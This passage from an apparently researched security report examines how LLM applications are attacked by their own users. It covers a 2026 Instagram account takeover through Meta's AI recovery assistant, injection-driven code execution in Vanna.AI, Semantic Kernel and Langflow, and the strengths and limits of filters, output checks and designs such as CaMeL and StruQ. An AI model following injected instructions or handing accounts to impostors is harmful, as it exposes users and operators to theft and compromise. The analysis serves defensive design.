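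The location mattered because Meta used it as a sign of identity. Meta had said in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its recovery system was getting better at recognising familiar devices and locations, and that users could also verify themselves with a selfie video. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts*, which cites a security blog, some attackers got past the selfie check with AI-generated videos based on the victim's public photographs.

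A simpler check, of the email address, would have stopped them. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, its AI-assisted recovery system, "High Touch Support", failed to verify that the address in the request matched the one on the account. When somebody gave an address that had never belonged to the account, the system sent a reset link there instead of rejecting the request.

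The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the Instagram breach, including 30 in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The total is probably too high. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 people there was an upper bound, because it included every user whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an outsider had likely entered. Some of the people who entered those accounts may have been their owners. SecurityWeek reports that the national total is also an upper bound, so this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* is wrong to say "at least 20,225".

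The dates are less certain. The Decoder reports that Telegram channels first mentioned the method in late March, and that Meta released an emergency fix on 29 May, two days before the official discovery date. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access on 2 June, the day after Meta announced that it had fixed the problem. Some of them may have lost access because Meta was locking affected accounts. Members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, but they were also selling stolen accounts. Meta confirmed that the most famous victim, the Obama White House account, was hacked, but disputes that the hackers used this method.

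Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required affected users to authenticate again before using their accounts. It told Nebraska that it would not relaunch the tool until the system checked the email address against existing account information before starting any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms.

### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack

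Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The Decoder reports that the attackers bypassed it "entirely", and Quartz (2026) also describes the flaw as a way around it. But Meta's letter says that an attacker who had reset the password could log in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication.

Krebs on Security reports that the attackers also said the method failed against protected accounts, and unlike Meta, they had no reason to play down the damage. A 10 June correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) may explain the conflict. Attackers could request password resets for protected accounts but couldn't take the accounts over.

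The better evidence indicates that two-factor authentication worked. Meta's count of 20,225 accounts can't help settle whether it did, because it includes only accounts without two-factor authentication.

### The prompt, the model or the permissions

Meta told Nebraska that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug "in a separate code path". Willison (2026) wrote that the attack "hardly even qualifies as a prompt infection" (evidently meaning "injection") and told developers not to connect a support bot to anything that allows an account takeover in one step. The Decoder, however, calls the case both a confused deputy and, at its core, a prompt injection.

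This dispute is partly about terminology. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which this attack doesn't seem to resemble. The request was manipulative input by this report's broader definition, because the attacker sought authority over an account that wasn't his. It also counts as contamination under the swap test, because the assistant would have harmed nobody if the attacker had asked for a reset link for his own account, sent to the address already on file.

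But the prompt may have contained nothing that could reveal the theft. Suppose an account's owner has lost access to her old email address, and a thief wants the same account. Both might type the same username and make the same request to change the account's email address. The model can't help the owner without also helping the thief unless it has evidence from outside the conversation, such as a code sent to a device the owner has already registered.

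The developer could put such evidence in the prompt, perhaps as a note that the device is unfamiliar, but the result would then depend on how the model weighed the note against the user's story. Ordinary code can treat the same evidence the same way every time.

The permissions were a more important fault than the model, and they are what Meta repaired. If Meta had left the check out but used a model that refused 98% of these requests, an attacker would still have had about an even chance of succeeding within 35 independent attempts. Repairing the check and keeping the original model would have prevented the reset link from going to the attacker's address at all.

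Meta's description and Willison's could therefore both be accurate. Code failed to compare two addresses, and Meta had connected an assistant to a recovery process in which that one failure was enough for someone to lose an account. Meta did not explain in its letter whether the model or ordinary code accepted the new address. If ordinary code did, training the model differently might not have prevented the failure.

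Replacing the assistant with a person might not have prevented the takeovers either. The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers trick human staff into giving away accounts too. A system that refuses to send reset links to unregistered addresses protects accounts from both careless employees and compliant models.

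### Questions that become queries or code

In the Instagram case, Meta had decided in advance what the tool could do. Other applications run commands that the model writes for each request. For example, the bookshop's manager might ask which atlases sold best in March. A model could turn his question into a query in SQL, a database language, and the application would run the query and show him the result. The manager doesn't need to know SQL, but his question determines what the database does.

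Vanna.AI is a programming library for building such applications. In 2024 JFrog found that a user's question could make it run the user's own code on the machine hosting it. The library handled a question in four steps:

1. It asked a model to write an SQL query that would answer the question.
2. It ran the query on the database.
3. It sent a model a second prompt, asking for code in the programming language Python to draw a chart of the results.
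4. It ran that code.

The second prompt contained both the user's question and the query from the first step. The library inserted the question into the system message, so the model received the user's words labeled as the developer's. The library enabled charts by default.

JFrog first tried a simple instruction to abandon the task. The model complied, but its reply wasn't valid SQL, so the database rejected it and blocked the attack by accident. JFrog then worded a question so that the first step produced a valid query containing an instruction, which passed into the second prompt. The model followed the instruction and added JFrog's code to the chart code, and the library ran both. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. Vanna.AI's maintainer responded with a guide to making applications safer.

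Two flaws disclosed in 2026 show that the problem extends beyond one library. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in its Semantic Kernel toolkit. Its researchers demonstrated the flaw with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search function with "Paris" as the city. The toolkit used that value in a filter for the list of hotels and executed the filter as code. A user who could influence the value could therefore run a program on the machine hosting the agent. The flaw affected agents whose search function used the toolkit's in-memory store with its default settings.

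The other flaw was in Langflow, a tool for building agents. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail*, Langflow's CSV Agent component always permitted dangerous code, which gave the model a tool that runs Python on the server even if the developer didn't want it. OSV's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, rates the severity at 9.8, partly because an attacker needed no account or special privileges. Langflow fixed it in version 1.8.0.

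| Software | What the model produces | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vanna.AI | An SQL query, then chart code | The database runs the query and the library runs the code |
| Semantic Kernel | A search value, such as a city | The toolkit puts it in a filter and executes the filter |
| Langflow's CSV Agent | Python code | A tool runs it on the server |

These cases need different repairs. The Semantic Kernel flaw resembles SQL injection because the city is only ever a value, and ordinary code can keep that value separate from the command, whatever the model passes on. Vanna.AI's users want the model to write the command itself, so there is no fixed command to put their words into and a parameterised query can't help.

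The developer can still restrict what the command can do. JFrog recommends running generated code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, and warns developers not to rely on the system prompt for protection. Leaving the user's question out of the second prompt would remove one way for an instruction to get in, though the query could still contain one.

A database account that can only read data would prevent a user from deleting the bookshop's orders, but not from reading another customer's. To prevent that, the database has to limit each query to the rows that belong to the person asking, so the application has to know who that person is.

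### Two designs for changing an email address

Suppose a bookshop customer asks the assistant to change the email address on an account.

In one design, the model decides whether the user is entitled to change the address on an account. The system prompt tells it to help only the account's owner and to ask for a name and a recent order number. The function that makes the change takes only the account and the new address. A stranger who has found a parcel label may know the name and order number, and one who hasn't can try to persuade the model to make the change anyway.

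In the other design, the customer has to log in first. The server then keeps a *session*, a record that links his browser to his account. When the model requests a change, the application runs the function only if the account in the request matches the account in the session. Text typed into the chat can influence which account the model puts in the request, but it can't change the account in the session.

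The developer can also remove the account from the function's inputs. The model then supplies only the new address, and the application takes the account from the session, so the model can't specify another user's account. This is close to Hardy's capability, because the session both identifies the account and carries permission to change it.

| Event | Model judges from the conversation | Application checks the session |
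|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks to change a customer's address | May succeed | Blocked |
| A customer asks for another customer's order | May succeed | Blocked, if the lookup has the same check |
| A customer lies about his own order to get a refund | May succeed | May succeed |
| A thief uses a customer's unlocked phone | May succeed | May succeed |
| The owner can't log in | May get help | Needs another way to prove identity |
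| The assistant repeats a false claim or writes abuse | Possible | Possible |

In the simulated shop of Nakash and colleagues, requiring authentication stopped nearly every planned attack, which offers some support for checks of this kind. But the agent there had to carry out the check itself. In the session design, the application carries out the check, even if the model treats a false story as true.

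The session check confirms who the customer is, but it doesn't confirm that he is telling the truth. The airline passenger who lied about having insurance was asking about his own booking, so a session check would not have stopped him. The application could have stopped him by looking up the insurance before allowing the change. No database records whether an atlas had a torn cover when it arrived, so the bookshop has to trust some claims or inspect the book.

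The shop can still limit how much a customer gains by lying. The principle of *least privilege* is to give a program only the powers its task requires. The refund function could accept only orders from the logged-in account, pay only the card that bought the book, and refund each order once, up to the price paid. A customer who spent £40 could then gain at most £40, however many messages he sent. These limits don't make the model harder to deceive. The shop could also require a member of staff to approve larger refunds.

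A thief with an unlocked phone is already logged in as the owner. Requiring confirmation from the old email address may stop him, unless he can read that email on the same phone.

Account recovery is harder because the people who need it can't log in. A session check on Meta's recovery tool would have turned away everyone the tool was for. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original email address or to a device the owner has already verified. This works for someone who has only forgotten a password, but an owner who has lost both the address and the device can't pass. Recovering a locked Instagram account through ordinary support can take weeks, according to the security blog quoted by Krebs on Security. Meta was trying to shorten that wait, but loosening the check to help these owners also makes it easier for thieves to take over accounts.

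Authorisation also has no effect on responses that call no tool. The assistant can still tell a customer that the shop accepts returns for a year, or write a cruel poem about a member of staff, even when every permission in the application works correctly.

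## Filters and designs that do not rely on a clean prompt

Login checks and refund limits restrict what the bookshop's assistant can do, but the customer's words still reach the model and affect its replies. A developer can try to stop harmful messages before they reach the model, check each reply before the customer receives it, or remove the customer's words from the prompt before the model replies.

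### Input classifiers

An *input classifier* is a second, usually smaller model that scores how likely each message is to be malicious. The application blocks messages that score above a threshold. A higher threshold blocks fewer messages from honest customers but lets more attacks through.

Developers train some of these classifiers on prompt injections and others on harmful content such as hate speech, and a classifier trained to detect one detects the other less reliably. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, a content filter from Meta, which flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of injected instructions. An instruction to skip the order check contains nothing hateful or dangerous, so a content filter can easily miss it.

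Filters trained on injections often react to a prompt's topic instead of its intent. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a DeBERTa model to detect injections. It scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure of both missed attacks and false alarms on which 1 is perfect, but it wrongly flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security and related subjects, taken from public collections. A bookshop customer who wants a book about attacks on language models could write such a prompt.

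Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector had given many harmless prompts scores close to those of real attacks. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest average false-alarm rate on these prompts was 23%. A simple keyword matcher caught only 3.5% of injections in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of a larger set of harmless prompts, which included some written to be especially difficult. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar pattern in another filter, Granite, whose false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6% as the number of attack-like words in harmless prompts rose from one to three.

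Some filters miss fewer unsafe prompts and also flag fewer safe ones. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 filters, found that PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The rates below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the filters.

| Filter | Attacks or unsafe prompts missed | Harmless text flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% | *TRACE* |
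| Llama Guard 3 8B, on curated violations | 15% | 9% | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, on injections | 46% | 10% | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 58% | 18% | Shire and Kim |
| PromptGuard 2 | 63% | 15% | Shire and Kim |

Shire and Kim chose harmless prompts that were likely to provoke false alarms, so their rates are much higher than most applications would see. On a more ordinary set of prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. The type of text can matter more than the choice of filter. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that one popular detector flagged 1.2% of harmless emails but 67% of harmless tool outputs from a test of software agents. A developer who tested it only on emails would not expect so many false alarms on tool outputs such as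 the results of order lookups.

The miss rates may understate how often a determined attacker would get past the filters, because the attackers in Shire and Kim's test couldn't revise their messages after seeing them blocked. The test also used single messages. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes that malicious intent may emerge over several turns and be impossible to identify from any one of them.

A plausible lie is even harder to filter out, because an honest customer could send the same words, as a real account owner could have in the Instagram case.

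### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a shopping service receives 1,000,000 ordinary messages and 5,000 malicious ones a day. Its filter misses 1% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones, which would be better than any result in the table above.

| | Malicious | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4,950 | 10,000 | 14,950 |
| Let through | 50 | 990,000 | 990,050 |

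Only 4,950 of the 14,950 alarms are right, or about a third. The filter is 99% accurate on both kinds of message, but there are 200 times as many ordinary messages, so 1% of them outnumbers nearly all the attacks. In general, if a share π of messages is malicious, the filter catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

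f would have to fall to about 0.5% for half of this filter's alarms to be right, and to about 0.055% for nine in ten.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) designed the detector in *PromptShield* with this problem in mind. With its threshold set to allow false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless text, it caught 65.3% of injections. PromptGuard caught 9.4% at the same false-alarm rate. If these rates held at the shopping service, the new detector would block 1,000 ordinary messages and 3,265 malicious ones, so 77% of its alarms would be right. It would miss another 1,735 malicious messages.

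The service might get worse results, though. Jacob and colleagues counted ordinary chat as free of injections because "a user is unlikely to directly attack themselves". That assumption is reasonable for a general chatbot with no developer's rules to break, but a customer who attacks a shop's assistant is attacking the shop rather than themselves.

Studies of related tasks have also found that false alerts outnumber true ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that produced about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. *HALLMARK* (2026) studied false input by testing how well models check academic references, which should be easier to verify than most claims because real papers have public records. If 2% of references were wrong, GPT-5.1 would flag about 24 correct references for every wrong one.

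Having staff review the alarms would be expensive. At one minute each, reviewing 14,950 alarms a day would take 249 hours, or the full working day of 31 people. Blocking every flagged message avoids this expense but leaves 10,000 ordinary messages a day unanswered.

A developer can reduce false alarms by checking fewer messages. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only where the stakes are high, since attacks make up a larger share of the cases there. Suppose 20,000 of the service's ordinary messages and 2,500 of its malicious ones ask for refunds. A filter with the same 1% error rates, used only on these messages, would catch 2,475 attacks and raise 200 false alarms, so 93% of its alarms would be correct. It would miss attacks that don't involve refunds, such as attempts to make the assistant insult somebody.

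The 50 missed attacks matter too. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called 99% "a failing grade" in application security because attackers look for the remaining 1%. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts against this filter has about a 63% chance of getting at least one message past it, though that message still has to work on the model. The shop may be able to tolerate an occasional wrongful refund of £40, but it can't accept the same failure rate for account takeovers.

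Repeated attempts also help identify an attacker, so the service can count alarms per account and suspend somebody who sets off 20 in an hour. It has to allow for honest customers who set off many alarms in a short time, such as a security researcher buying books for work.

### Checking the response

Filtering users' messages doesn't let a developer predict what the model will write. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 2026) describes a security test that the French company Quarkslab ran on a customer support assistant. The rules in the system prompt led the assistant to refuse every direct question about itself, but its answers to other requests revealed internal procedures written for support staff. Because a rule about questions does not check the answers, the application also needs a separate check on the model's output.

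An *output check* can be ordinary code or another model. Code can search a response for a secret token, or block any response that promises a refund if the assistant hasn't looked up the order. A second model can compare the response with the shop's policy and catch an incorrect statement that customers have a year to return a book. Neither can determine whether the atlas smelled of smoke when it arrived.

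In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) checked both inputs and outputs to stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical weapons. They wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate examples of each, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. The input classifier also blocks attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to the output classifier. The output classifier scores the response at every token and can stop it partway.

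With both classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that weren't in the training data, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million messages, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

When a filter stops a response partway, the customer has already received the words sent before that point. In an early test of the system, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. A developer can avoid this by holding back the whole response until the check finishes, but the customer then waits longer. Tool calls should always wait for the check, because an action such as a refund is harder to undo than text shown to the customer.

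A response can look harmless on its own but be harmful as an answer to a particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore describes a classifier that judges the response together with the conversation. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older system (about 19 per million) and two in 226,000 against the new one (about 9 per million). The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

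To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. False alarms at the first stage therefore use extra computing time but don't by themselves cause refusals. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts had bypassed an earlier two-stage version using automated tools and substantial effort.

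These are the best results for any filter described here, but the task suits a filter because instructions for making a chemical weapon are forbidden no matter who asks. A promise of a refund may be right for one order and wrong for another, so a shop's output check needs the order record as well as the response. If the check is a language model and receives the conversation, the customer can try to manipulate it too.

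### Rewriting the message

The application can also change the message before the model receives it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to remove text that resembles the markers between parts of the prompt. Inexact copies can work almost as well as exact ones, as the misspelled role markers did, so StruQ also trains the model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data. With both measures, attacks using slightly altered markers, such as one missing a colon, succeeded no more than 1% of the time, compared with about 90% on an unprotected Llama model.

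Another option is to have a model paraphrase the message. This can break up attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, but a faithful paraphrase would preserve a lie or a request for a cruel poem. A looser paraphrase might drop details the application needs, such as the order number.

| Method | Manipulative input | Toxic input | False input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Catches familiar attack wording, but rarely a plausible story | Catches openly abusive words, even when the user is only quoting them | Catches little unless it has a source to check |
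| Output check | Catches broken rules that show in the response or tool call | Catches abuse however the user asked for it, including accurate translations | Catches claims that contradict a record |
| Rewriting | Removes imitation markers and some exact strings | Can remove slurs, but not the purpose of a request | Leaves the claim in place |

### Removing the customer's words before the reply

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes designs that limit the damage even when an attack gets past every filter. One of them, *context minimisation*, guards against attacks by the user. The paper's example is a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to make it offer a large discount, much as Bakke did in Watsonville.

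At the bookshop, the design would work like this:

1. A customer asks for the price of an atlas and tells the assistant to quote one pound.
2. The model receives the message, but the application accepts only a query from it, in this case a price lookup with the atlas's catalogue number.
3. Ordinary code checks that the query has a permitted form and runs it on the shop's catalogue, which returns £40.
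4. The application builds a new prompt from the developer's instructions, the query and the result. It leaves out the customer's message.
5. The model writes the reply from the new prompt.

If P₁ and P₂ are the developer's instructions for the two model calls and U is the customer's message, then

q = f(P₁ + U), d = D(q), and the reply is f(P₂ + q + d),

where D runs the query q on the database and d is the result. U doesn't appear in the last expression, so it can affect the reply only through q. If a hostile message and an ordinary one lead to the same query, the model writes both replies from the same prompt, and the swap test can't find any contamination. The application also has to leave out the conversation history, because the customer's earlier messages would otherwise bring back the words that it has just removed.

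This also protects against abuse. Even if the customer swears at the assistant, the model that writes the reply receives only a catalogue number and a price, so it has no abusive tone to mirror.

### What still gets through the query

The protection depends on how much the query can hold. A query that holds only a catalogue number has no room for an instruction. If the query has a free-text field, such as "customer's reason", the model may copy an instruction from the message into that field, and the instruction then goes into the second prompt.

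Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this leak in a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a database or a doctor, and then explains the diagnosis to the patient. Removing the patient's message before the explanation isn't enough, because the summary may still contain an instruction. The chatbot can leave out the summary too, but then it can't respond to anything the patient said when it explains the diagnosis. Alternatively, it can record the symptoms in a fixed form with no open-ended answers, so the form can't contain an instruction.

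A fixed form can still carry a false statement. If the form has a box for "arrived damaged", a dishonest customer can get it ticked as easily as an honest one, and the model that writes the reply will treat the damage as a fact. The form may make the lie more convincing, because the lie then looks like the shop's own data.

Users can also influence what the query leaves out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine by showing passages from its official leaflet. A user could persuade the model to skip the warnings about who shouldn't take the medicine. A screenshot of the answer would then be misleading, even though every passage in it is genuine.

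The design also makes the assistant less helpful. The customer with the torn atlas mentioned that he had thrown away the box and asked who would pay the postage. If the query records only "return, damaged item", the reply may mention neither point. It will be in English even if he wrote in Spanish, unless the developer has added a field for language. Each new field makes the assistant more useful but also lets the customer influence more of the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason about these trade-offs in case studies and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

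### Fixed menus and human approval

A stricter design lets the model only choose from a fixed list of actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the *action-selector* pattern. A support assistant might have three choices: link to the customer's last order, open the password settings, or open the payment settings. The application carries out the choice and shows the result, and the model writes no reply. A manipulative customer can at most get the wrong action from the list, so he can't make the assistant write a poem or promise a discount.

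Every option on the menu has to be safe for a hostile user to choose. If the menu includes "refund this order" and the model decides whether the customer deserves a refund, a customer can still get one by lying convincingly. The menu also fails honest customers whose requests the developer didn't anticipate. Someone who wants to know whether an atlas shows a border as it was before 1990 will get nothing useful from the three choices above, though shops use language models partly to answer such questions.

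A looser alternative is a classifier that lets the full assistant answer any message about the right topic. It can be easy to get around because it makes a single decision for the whole message, so a customer can add an unrelated request to a question about books.

The application can ask a person to approve actions that the menu can't make safe. Many assistants ask the user, which protects him from instructions hidden in an email or web page. But this doesn't protect the bookshop from a dishonest customer, who will approve his own refund. Staff have to approve the refund instead, and they need to check the order itself because the assistant's summary may repeat the customer's false claims.

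Staff approval is slow, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest three levels to reduce the number of requests: a basic check for harmless lookups, a light confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and strict approval for irreversible actions such as payments. Approval also gives the attacker a human judgement to target, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and a customer who can't fool the model might still fool a tired employee.

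### Defences that trust the user

Some of the strongest defences against prompt injection protect an honest user from third parties, so they treat the user's instruction as trusted. This suits an email assistant because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, it has the same access as its user, who gains nothing by attacking it. But the bookshop's assistant uses the shop's powers, so its user may gain a lot by attacking it.

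In Willison's account of CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, one model turns the user's command into a short program. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts details such as an email address from untrusted documents. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks that origin against a policy before every tool call. An instruction hidden in a document therefore can't add a step to the program, but a hostile user still can, because the program is based on the user's command.

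But if a dishonest customer asks for a refund to his own card, the first model writes a program that issues it. The order number and the card came from the user, so their origin gives the software no grounds to block the refund. Tallam and Miller criticise CaMeL for assuming that the user's first message is benign, and propose screening it for suspicious links, override phrases and unusual text. This screening would have the same limits as input classifiers, and would miss a polite lie that contains none of those signs.

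CaMeL can still help if the developer writes policies that treat the user as untrusted, such as one that allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase. However, a shop could enforce this authorisation rule without CaMeL. The rule also wouldn't stop a false or abusive reply, because CaMeL controls actions and isn't designed to prevent harmful text.

StruQ trusts the developer's instruction and treats everything in the data part of the input as untrusted, including text from users. An application that only sorts complaints can put the customer's message in the data part. StruQ's training reduced the success of the handwritten attacks tested to below 2%, but stronger attacks, optimised by computer against the model, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama. Chen and colleagues state that StruQ is "not applicable" to open-ended chatbots, because users would have to mark which parts of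 their messages were instructions and which were data.

Its successors differ on whether the user is trusted. *SecAlign* (2024) describes a trusted system designer and an untrusted user. The next version, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), trusts both the system message and the user's message, adds a separate role for outside data, and excludes attacks by a malicious user from its scope. A developer who upgraded from *SecAlign* to *Meta-SecAlign* and kept putting customers' messages in the user role would get no protection against those customers.

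| Design | Who or what it trusts | What it offers against a hostile user |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ and SecAlign | The developer's instruction | Protection when the user's text is only data to process |
| Meta-SecAlign | The developer and the user | None for text in the user role |
| CaMeL | The user's command | Limits on tool calls, if the developer writes policies against the user |
| Context minimisation | The developer and the database | A reply that the user can influence only through the query |
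| Fixed menu | The developer's list of actions | A choice among actions, with no control over wording |
| Staff approval | Employees and the records they check | A second judgement, which the user can also try to deceive |

Other recent work makes the same assumption as CaMeL. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) assumes that system and user prompts are trusted, and *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explicitly excludes direct injection by the user. These papers state this limit, but a developer who reads only that a defence "stops prompt injection" could easily miss it.

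*AgentVisor* (2026) is an exception because it includes hostile users among its attackers. It represents their input as a harmless request with a malicious instruction added, and counts an attack as successful if it causes an unauthorised tool call. This describes a customer who asks about an atlas and then tells the assistant to ignore its rules, but not one who lies about the atlas's condition to get a refund. The lying customer's message contains no added instruction to remove, and the assistant has permission to give the refund he asks for.
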